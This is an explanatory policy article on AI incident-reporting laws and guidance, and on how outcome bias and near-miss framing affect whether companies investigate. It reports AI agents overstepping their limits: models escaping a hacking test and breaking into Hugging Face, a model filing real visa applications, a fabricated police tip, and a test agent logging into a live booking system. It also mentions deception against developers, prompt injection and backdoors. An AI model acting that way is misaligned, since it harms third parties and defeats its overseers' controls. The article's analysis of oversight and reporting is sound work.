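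- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

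Only the clause on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it is hard to apply to a new alert. An odd log entry doesn't show that a model deceived anyone, let alone that catastrophic risk has increased. Someone would have to investigate to find out, so the duty to report gives a developer a reason not to investigate.

The deadline has a similar weakness because it runs from discovery, so it never starts if the company doesn't notice the incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody at the company noticed for 72 days, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The tip fell far short of a critical safety incident, but if it had been one, Anthropic would still have had 15 days to report it after noticing.

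SB 53 requires a report but not an investigation. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The report doesn't have to give a cause. A company that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

The one indirect route to a duty to investigate is a developer's own safety framework. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they must follow it. A large developer that promised to look for root causes would have to do so, but it can promise much less. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence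 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

The law reduces one deterrent to reporting by limiting what becomes public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records act, and the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, starting in January 2027. However, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services can pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government.

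### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which will also require independent audits, cut the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition as California. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, described by Sidhu and colleagues, tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage. Because the final version adopts California's definition, a company that operates in both New York and California can apply a single test.

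Officials will hear about a disaster sooner under the shorter deadline, but it doesn't add any events to the list. It also leaves less time to investigate before reporting, so first reports will probably contain little about causes. There may also be very few reports. Fischer and Presta, writing on 30 November 2026, judged that no breakout by an AI agent had yet clearly met the definition.

### Serious incidents in the EU

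The EU AI Act attaches both of its reporting duties to the term "serious incident". An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

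The definition therefore leaves out near-misses. Fundamental rights are a partial exception, because a company can breach an obligation to protect them before anyone is harmed.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. The company that provides the system has 2 days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report any other reportable incident. Unlike SB 53, Article 73 requires the company to investigate after it reports, assess the risk and take corrective action. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so a company should confirm the start date before relying on these deadlines.

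Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns this into commitments for its signatories, who agree to identify, assess and reduce systemic risks, partly through incident reporting. According to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), the Code names four areas of high risk: weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

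The Commission has also published a reporting template. Sidhu and colleagues note that under it, companies initially report only what went wrong and the likely cause, and give the definitive root cause in a final report. A company must therefore do some investigating before it files a final report, but it can do all of that work itself. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a British-American think tank, points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers share the lessons with one another.

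### Control incidents in the federal guidance

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which defines an "SI control incident" in a way that doesn't depend on harm. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for highly capable AI agents. The document is mainly for organisations that train or test these agents.

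A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on a task, or the measures that keep the agents under human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affected no one outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

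The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, but a control incident can also involve an unauthorised payment or a message to an outsider.

Besides a notice to the government, the guidance also calls for root-cause analysis and after-action reports, according to Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. National Law Review lists the evidence companies should keep for this work, such as time-stamped, tamper-evident logs, the model's weights, and records of actions that controls blocked. Companies should also check whether similar agents were involved or had the same control failure. Before restarting an agent, they should verify that the strengthened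 controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions.

After meeting any legal duties, companies can share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should tell the public the details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

Each company largely decides what counts as "significant". The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses, and they list severity scoring as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore both follow the guidance and still treat the same event differently.

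The hotel-booking agent's login to the live system looks like a control incident, but the operator's own settings file contained that system's address, so someone could argue that the operator had instructed the agent to log in there. The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error, but the booking agent only followed the address it was given. The event would at least count as a control near-miss.

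### Actions directed by an adversary

The federal definition excludes actions that an adversary directed. If an agent copies private files because it followed hidden instructions on a web page, the agencies treat the action as instructed. They do the same if someone deliberately planted a backdoor in the model. In neither case would they treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident.

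In a TechRadar article, an executive at the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot. The executive also objects that the guidance is written for AI laboratories, although about half of the incidents those laboratories had disclosed reached an outside party. Mitiga has an interest in the argument because it sells security services to potential victims, but the observation about who was affected is fair.

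The exclusion makes sense because an agent that obeys an attacker and an agent that oversteps its limits unprompted need different fixes, and mixing the two kinds of event would make the records harder to learn from. But a team often can't tell them apart until it has investigated what the agent read before it acted. A team that assumes an attack could pass the event to the security department, where nobody may ask why the agent was able to do so much damage. It would be better to record the event as a possible control incident first, then remove it from the count if the team finds an attacker.

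NIST may close part of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes plans to revise the agency's main guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible second part, misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

The White House is moving faster but less precisely. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during testing. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. In response, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm.

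*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House AI task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". But the task force advises the president, and its demand came without a legal definition, a deadline in hours or a stated penalty. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. The task force also put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

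Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, has said it is considering mandatory reporting. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. It was created on 4 October, so the deadline is about the start of February 2027. For now, the companies have only signed a voluntary accord that President Trump called "morally binding".

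CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael talked about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents at the task force's 12 November meeting. The task force also encouraged regulators not to punish companies overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks, according to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. Geller describes this relief as being for companies under attack, not for developers that report their own agents.

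Requiring immediate disclosure can conflict with careful investigation. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health-statistics portal, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. The phased reporting that Wei and Heim suggest would let companies report quickly and still investigate carefully, but nobody has yet announced whether the federal process will work this way.

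A separate federal rule on cyberattacks is closer to completion. It would require most companies in 16 critical sectors, except small businesses, to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours, probably starting in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The company that was attacked would have to report. If an AI agent broke into a bank, the bank might have to report it while the agent's developer did not. The 72 hours would start when the company "reasonably believes" that an incident has occurred, before it has established all the facts.

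Federal standards could also change what California enforces. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer chooses to follow the federal standard, any failure to meet it violates state law, so even a voluntary federal document could become binding on developers that choose it. The October guidance probably doesn't qualify, because its definition is broad but it only requests sharing.

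### The Hugging Face incident under each rule

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their closed environment during an internal test of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The clauses on weights and on loss of control don't apply, because both require a death or injury. OpenAI lost control of its models for a time, but no one was killed or injured. For the same reason, the weights clause doesn't apply whether or not the models accessed anyone's weights.

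The clause on catastrophic risk comes close to applying. The conduct it covers includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the models seem to have done both. But the harm was too small on the natural reading, under which a catastrophic risk has materialised only when more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that much smaller losses are reportable because the risk was present in July and some harm came of it, but California's conclusion suggests that the state did not read the clause that way.

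The deception clause was the most likely to apply because it doesn't require harm. Whether it did apply depends largely on what counts as a deceptive technique. Using a software flaw to get out of a closed environment subverts the developer's controls, but it doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. The exception for tests probably doesn't settle the matter, because this test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to make the models deceive OpenAI. The clause also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now work around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A cautious company could have reported under this clause, but it would have needed a detailed reconstruction of what the models did to know whether it had to.

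It is still unclear whether the EU rule required OpenAI to report the attack. The attack caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious damage to property, so it arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. That response may discourage other developers from reporting when they aren't sure they have to, although accepting a thin report would encourage inadequate disclosure.

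The attack easily fits the federal definition because the models took significant actions without instruction, and those actions compromised the controls containing the test. There is no sign that an adversary directed the models. But the agencies published the definition three months after the attack, and it would not have required anyone to report it.

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, even though it fell below the state's reporting threshold. The suit relies on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and also calls the company's conduct a public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. This has not been proven, but the case shows that an event can lead to a lawsuit over what a developer knew even when no law required the developer to report it.

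### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues tried to find out which kinds of incident a set of criteria would miss. They drew on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Causation: was AI a cause of the event?
2. Scope: does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
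3. Immediate escalation: did the event involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of the developer's control? If so, it goes straight to escalation, whether or not any harm has followed.
4. Pattern: does the event share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them together.
5. Harm: has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
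6. Spread: does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: has permanent damage in one country had effects in others?
8. Near-miss: has a closely averted incident revealed a type of failure that affects other systems or countries?

The outcome is "escalate" if the event needs international coordination, "alert" if sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" if it needs no international response. The researchers applied these criteria to ten documented incidents, asking what evidence would have been available at different times. They also varied the details of each case to see when the outcome would change.

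| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
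| Alleged plotters in India planned to use the poison ricin, with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-made articles | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

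The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events where AI's role was clear, such as the espionage case. The Moltbook exposure also qualified as a near-miss. Researchers had gained access to about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens in under three minutes. The actual harm was low, but it could have been severe if an attacker had gained access first.

The ricin case shows a risk in asking about causation before applying the near-miss criterion. The paper calls the case a near-miss, but it never reaches that criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Many uninvestigated events will also lack that confirmation, so a company that discards events with unknown causes will discard some because it hasn't investigated them.

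Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria by working through the cases themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results and that ten incidents can't represent every risk. They report that the image and psychological-harm cases passed the severity test once they assessed the events as a group. But they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that their scale has no way to add categories together. Their decisions to escalate these two cases seem to rest more on judgement than on the written test.

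### Four ways that rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues read the laws alongside the ten cases and identified four features of current rules that lead to under-detection. They didn't test each case against SB 53 or the EU AI Act, so the paper gives no rate at which those laws miss incidents.

Rules often require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the danger is visible earlier. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon but be unable to see what that person does next, while outsiders who could see the harm don't know about the conversation. Gomez and colleagues say that SB 53's clause on stolen weights can apply to property damage, but the enacted clause covers only death or bodily injury, so the problem is a little worse than they describe.

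Current rules also assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, each of which might rank as a minor or moderate harm. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply to "a single incident", and the law does not provide for adding related incidents together. The same problem affects near-misses. If ten teams at a company each find a test agent on a live system and close the ticket, nobody has reason to suspect a problem with how the company issues passwords.

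Some legal thresholds are hard to test. To know whether an event infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a developer would have to list those obligations, decide what infringes each one and work out how an infringement would appear in its own data. SB 53's two numerical thresholds are much clearer, but they leave out a wide range of harmful events. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, which would fall far below both.

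Finally, the rules are designed for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This harm has no clear start or end date, so a rule would either be triggered permanently or miss it altogether. Gomez and colleagues suggest reporting abnormal changes in its rate or severity, which requires companies to agree on what to measure and to keep measuring it.

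### The argument over a narrow rule

SB 53's high threshold was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, then convened experts to propose a framework. An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch, with transparency as its main tool. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains the reasoning behind starting with structured transparency, which is to gather evidence for later rules without halting the development of a valuable technology.

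A narrow rule also has practical advantages. A death is easy to recognise, so most of SB 53's clauses leave little room for dispute. Companies spend less time on paperwork, and officials receive few trivial reports, which matters most if, as Sidhu and colleagues note, someone must review each one by hand.

The burden would depend on where the new reporting threshold was set. Four large developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar's article, which puts the true number at probably over 80. That is about 8 to 20 a month across all four companies, and a state office could read that many reports. But the developers chose what to disclose, and a rule that covered every close call could produce far more.

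The need for evidence is the strongest argument for starting with a law like SB 53, and also the best argument for lowering the reporting threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It also concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state did not require a report on the Hugging Face attack, one of the most informative failures of the year. The public's information about the attack came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators.

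State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has said that Newsom should have accepted the original, broader one. GovAI's brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. SB 53 already covers some internal events, since its reports must state whether internal use was involved, but an internal failure is reportable only if it meets one of the four definitions.

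OpenAI has asked for changes too. On 22 August 2026, a month after disclosing the attack, it called on California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for potential serious incidents. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it described these as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Engadget presents the request as a reversal of OpenAI's opposition to the bill in 2024, but SB 53 dates from 2025. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom criticised fragmented state rules without naming SB 53.

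California does not appear to have amended SB 53 as of early December 2026. The law provides for an annual review, beginning by January 2027, of which models and developers count as "frontier". That review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which legislators would have to reconsider separately.

OpenAI's proposal would be an improvement in one respect, because it covers conduct that "could" compromise a third party, which includes near-misses. But it is closely tailored to the Hugging Face attack. The false police tip compromised nobody's confidential information, and neither did the visa applications, as far as is known. The quoted proposal calls for monitoring but doesn't mention investigation, so a developer could comply by running the monitor, and its staff would still decide how much time to spend on each alert.

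## How the description of an event changes the decision to investigate

The description of an alert partly determines how long staff spend on it. The engineer in the hotel-booking example could write: "Test agent had a wrong address in its settings. Corrected in four minutes, no guests affected." An equally accurate ticket would be: "Test agent logged in to the live booking system with a working password. Nothing would have stopped it from cancelling reservations." A manager who sees only the first ticket will probably close it.

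A framing effect occurs when different descriptions of the same facts lead people to different decisions. Outcome bias is the related tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what people knew when they made it. With outcome bias the facts themselves differ, since one event ended in harm and the other didn't. People discussing near-misses often confuse outcome bias with three framing effects, although the remedies differ.

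| Effect | What varies | In the booking case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | How the event ended | The agent read eleven bookings, or it cancelled three hundred |
| Success or narrow escape | What the near-miss seems to show | "No guests affected", or "nothing would have stopped it" |
| Gains or losses | How someone presents the choice | Investigating saves an expected $10,000, or closing the ticket loses it |
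| First label | The cause named on the ticket | "Configuration error", "test artefact" or "breach" |

The evidence is good for outcome bias, fair for near-misses that look like successes, and thin for the other two.

### The same decision with a different ending

In the first experiment of Baron and Hershey's classic *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70. The true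 effect may be larger, because each student rated both versions and many remembered and repeated their first answer.

The students may have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't. To rule this out, another experiment asked 40 participants to rate choices about gambles on a fair roulette wheel, on a scale from −30 to 30. In one case, a man could take $100 or a 50% chance of $200. Participants rated his choice to gamble at 3.0 when he won and −8.9 when he lost. The result of the option he turned down also affected the ratings, about half as much as his actual result did.

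One of the medical cases is closer to a decision about whether to investigate. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed not to treat it immediately unless the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but also give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the chance to only about 17%, so the X-ray can't justify treatment and isn't worth its cost. Participants still rated ordering it as a good decision and skipping it as a bad one. They judged the physician who skipped it more harshly when the woman turned out to have cancer (−9.3) than when she didn't (−1.0). When Baron and Hershey used the case again with 29 people, the two ratings were almost the same (−11.0 and −10.5), so the gap isn't a reliable result. But both groups disapproved of skipping a pointless X-ray. This is mildly encouraging for anyone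 who worries about under-investigation, though approving of a test in a questionnaire takes no money or effort.

The main finding has held up well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people recruited online, using hypotheses and an analysis plan published in advance. Each person saw only one version, which is closer to real life. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the difference was 0.77 standard deviations. Both effects are large for psychology, but they come from a single medical story.

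The two studies found different views on whether outcomes should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said no. Most of the online participants said yes, and the 44 who leaned towards no still gave higher ratings after a success. If a company tells its reviewers to ignore outcomes, some may therefore disagree with the instruction, and others may wrongly believe they are following it.

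Outcomes deserve some weight in practice. Baron and Hershey point out that if a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable sign of a bad decision. They add that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that worked. The same reasoning applies to reviewers at AI companies, who rarely know everything the team knew. Reviewers are biased when they keep relying on the outcome despite having better information, such as a log showing that the agent could have changed any booking.

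These experiments measured how people rate decisions, so any effect on whether anyone investigates is an inference. It is a plausible one, because a team that thinks it was fine to give test agents live passwords sees nothing to explain. Aiyer and colleagues also cite a more directly relevant study of professional behaviour, which found that basketball coaches were more likely to revise their strategy after a loss, even when the loss was so narrow that it provided almost no information.

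Neither medical study included a version with no outcome, so it is unclear whether a success makes people lenient or a failure makes them harsh. If only failures affect judgment, a reviewer who knows that a near-miss ended harmlessly judges it about as well as one who doesn't know how it ended, and hiding the outcome would achieve little.

### Why a lucky escape looks like a success

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space project. Participants read about the manager's decisions, which led to a successful mission, a near-miss or a failure. They gave the managers who had a near-miss ratings similar to those of the managers who succeeded, although luck had saved the near-miss projects, and rated both significantly higher than the managers who failed.

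A second set of experiments examined people's subsequent decisions. In one, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on failures, and one group also read a paragraph about near-misses. People in that group were more likely to choose a riskier course of action.

Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing calculated risk, the statistical probability of failure, from felt risk, how dangerous the situation seems. In their account, a near-miss lowers felt risk without necessarily lowering people's estimate of the probability, and people act on felt risk. They speculate that people calculate probability by following rules but sense danger by association, and that people associate a near-miss with things turning out fine.

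Asking staff to estimate the probability of harm may not be enough. An engineer could write "1%" on a ticket both before and after a near-miss and still feel that the problem had become less urgent. In that case, the estimate would help only if it triggered some action, for example under a company policy that a 1% chance of serious harm always gets at least a day of investigation.

Statistics can hide near-misses in the same way. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA study, warns about records that count only whether a launch passed or failed. In such records, a programme with several near-misses can look more reliable than a consistently healthy one that had a single unusual failure. Similarly, if an AI company counted only harmful incidents, a team with six near-misses and no incidents would look better than a team with one incident and no near-misses,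 and might get less attention from the people who decide where to investigate.

### "No guests affected" and "nothing would have stopped it"

Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argue in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that whether a near-miss makes people complacent depends on how they interpret it. In their experiments, which covered decisions about a household, a cruise and an oil rig, people who saw the near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and took more risk.

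Dillon calls an event a resilient near-miss when people see it as a disaster that was avoided, and they then take fewer precautions. In a vulnerable near-miss, people see a disaster that almost happened and take more precautions. Dillon writes on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, that every near-miss leaves some room for interpretation, so people can treat the same event as evidence that the threat is serious or irrelevant. If a tree happens to shield a house from a mudslide, the owner may feel safe behind the tree or may notice how close the mud came.

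Expertise may not be enough to prevent people from reading a near-miss as a sign of resilience. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* summarises an earlier study by the same three researchers, which compared how experts and members of the public chose flood insurance with and without a past near-miss. People who had experienced a near-miss perceived less risk, even though the information they had suggested that the risk was high.

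There are reasons to be careful with this work. Most of the experiments use hypothetical situations, and Dillon and Tinsley took part in nearly all of them, so the findings have been checked independently much less than those on outcome bias. PreventionWeb also mentions a 1998 field study that found no "cry wolf" effect, in which people stop heeding warnings after earlier false alarms. A false alarm is a little different from a near-miss, but both are dangers that ended harmlessly, so a simple theory that harmless endings make people complacent would predict the effect.

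The distinction between the two readings is still useful for AI incidents, because people naturally write "no customer impact" in the first line of a ticket. That is true and managers want to know it, but it also makes the resilient reading more likely. It is equally true that the agent could cancel reservations, but someone has to make an effort to find that out and write it down.

### When a near-miss is good news

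Feeling safer after a near-miss can be reasonable, because the event may be evidence that a safeguard works. Dillon and Tinsley's research concerns near-misses in which chance played a part, so it doesn't show that people are wrong to feel safer when a safeguard prevented the harm.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 50% chance that the live booking system has a working check to block changes by test agents. If the check works, 1% of attempted changes get through, and if it is broken, 90% do. The team's estimate of the chance that the next attempt gets through is the average of the two, 45.5%.

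Now an agent tries to cancel a reservation and the system refuses. A working check would refuse 99% of the time and a broken one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the check works rises from 50% to

0.5 × 0.99 / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 91%.

The chance that the next attempted change gets through falls to 0.91 × 1% + 0.09 × 90%, or about 9%.

The agent in the original case never tried to change anything, so its harmless visit is no evidence about the check. The odds are still even, and the estimate is still 45.5%.

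Both events are also partly bad news, because they suggest that agents reach the live system more often than the team had thought. Suppose the team now expects five attempted changes per 1,000 test runs instead of one.

| | Attempted changes per 1,000 runs | Chance that a change gets through | Harmful changes per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either event | 1 | 45.5% | 0.46 |
| After the system refuses a change | 5 | 9.2% | 0.46 |
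| After the lucky login | 5 | 45.5% | 2.3 |

When the system refuses a change, the team gets evidence that the check works, but also that agents reach the live system more often than it thought. These roughly cancel, so its estimate of the overall risk stays about the same. If the team had already known how often agents reach the live system, its estimate would have fallen to 0.09 harmful changes per 1,000 runs, and it would be right to relax. After the lucky login, the estimate is five times higher than before, yet the team could truthfully write "no guests affected" on both tickets.

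A lucky escape can sometimes justify a slightly lower estimate of the risk. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. Someone drawing from a deck learns about its colours from each card, unless they already know it is an ordinary deck. Suppose the team estimates that 10% of logins to the live system end in harm, based on evidence equivalent to ten past logins, one of them harmful. After another harmless login, the estimate should fall to 1 in 11, or 9.1%. If the team instead knows from its test schedule that a tenth of tasks involve changing bookings, the estimate shouldn't change.

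The Bayesian objection is therefore correct about safeguards, but lucky escapes usually justify only a little relief. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether their participants had been updating in this way, and concluded that people felt less in danger but did not necessarily think the probability was lower, which isn't what Bayes' rule would predict.

### Gains, losses and first labels

In the booking case, an investigation that costs $8,000 prevents an expected $10,000 of damage. The arithmetic is the same whether a manager hears that investigating saves $10,000 or that closing the ticket loses it. According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people usually prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average value but will gamble to avoid a certain loss. Investigating is a certain loss of staff time, and closing the ticket is a gamble that nothing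 will happen, so the theory seems to predict that managers will close too many tickets.

However, the pattern tends to reverse for unlikely events. People often pay too much to avoid a 1% chance of a large loss, which is one explanation of why they buy insurance. The theory thus gives no firm prediction about near-misses, and it would be unwise to design an incident process around it. It is better to put both the cost of investigating and the expected cost of not investigating on the ticket, so that the choice of description matters less.

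The first label on a ticket probably matters more, although this too is an inference, because it influences who reads the ticket and what they expect to find. "Configuration error" accurately describes a wrong address in a settings file, but it names a cause before anyone has investigated, and the engineer has already corrected that cause. "Test artefact" implies that the event was caused by the test and has no bearing on real use. "Breach" brings in the security team and the lawyers, who may ask the engineer to choose another word.

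A label that names a suspected cause can be useful. An engineer who has seen forty wrong addresses has good grounds for suspecting another one, and withholding that opinion would be wasteful. But when the suspicion appears in the ticket's title, readers can't tell whether it is informed or a quick guess. If the title described only what the system did, and a separate field gave the suspected cause and the evidence for it, readers would get the engineer's opinion without mistaking it for a finding.

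A company could easily test whether labels affect the decision to investigate by giving each of fifty old tickets a randomly chosen label and asking engineers how many hours they would spend on it.

### How a money threshold describes an event

A reporting threshold also gives staff a way to describe incidents. If a law requires a report of any incident that causes more than $1 million in losses, staff will start to write "below threshold" on tickets, and they could easily go from thinking "we don't have to report this" to thinking "this is unimportant". This is an inference from the experiments on outcomes and near-misses, none of which tested a legal threshold.

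A low loss may be only luck. Suppose an agent misprices some hotel rooms because of a typing error that can't recur, and the refunds cost $1.2 million, which is above the threshold for investigation. Suppose another agent gets access to payment accounts and does nothing with it, but if the fault remains, there is a 2% chance of a $200 million loss, which is an expected loss of $4 million. A company that investigates only losses above the threshold would examine the typing error and ignore the access to payment accounts, because the access has cost nothing so far.

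A threshold also turns a matter of degree into two categories. With a wide margin of error, an estimated loss of $950,000 is practically the same as one of $1,050,000, but once someone has described the first as "below the $1 million threshold", later readers may never see the estimate.

Some of this effect is unavoidable, since any reporting rule must draw a line somewhere and it helps a busy team to know that no report is due. But a company could at least replace "below threshold" with "No report is legally required. This does not affect whether we investigate", which takes only a few seconds longer to read. To test whether this helps, the company could split its reviewers into three groups and show one the short wording, one the longer wording, and one the ticket with no mention of the law.

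### What has helped at NASA and the airlines

People who run safety programmes can, to some extent, change how their staff see near-misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes a study of anomalies recorded during NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. NASA was more likely to recognise near-misses, rather than treat them as successes, when its leaders emphasised safety and the significance of a project. One of the researchers stressed that talking about safety isn't enough, because employees are good at noticing what their managers really care about.

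These observations come from real missions, so they are more relevant than a questionnaire but harder to interpret. An important project may also have more engineers, better instruments and closer outside scrutiny, any of which could lead staff to recognise more near-misses. Experiments help because the researcher decides who gets which message. In three such studies, short messages about accountability, the importance of a project or the need to avoid risk led MBA students and NASA managers and contractors to examine near-misses more critically. The effect appeared in both kinds of research, so it is probably real, but it may fade once staff have read the same message many times.

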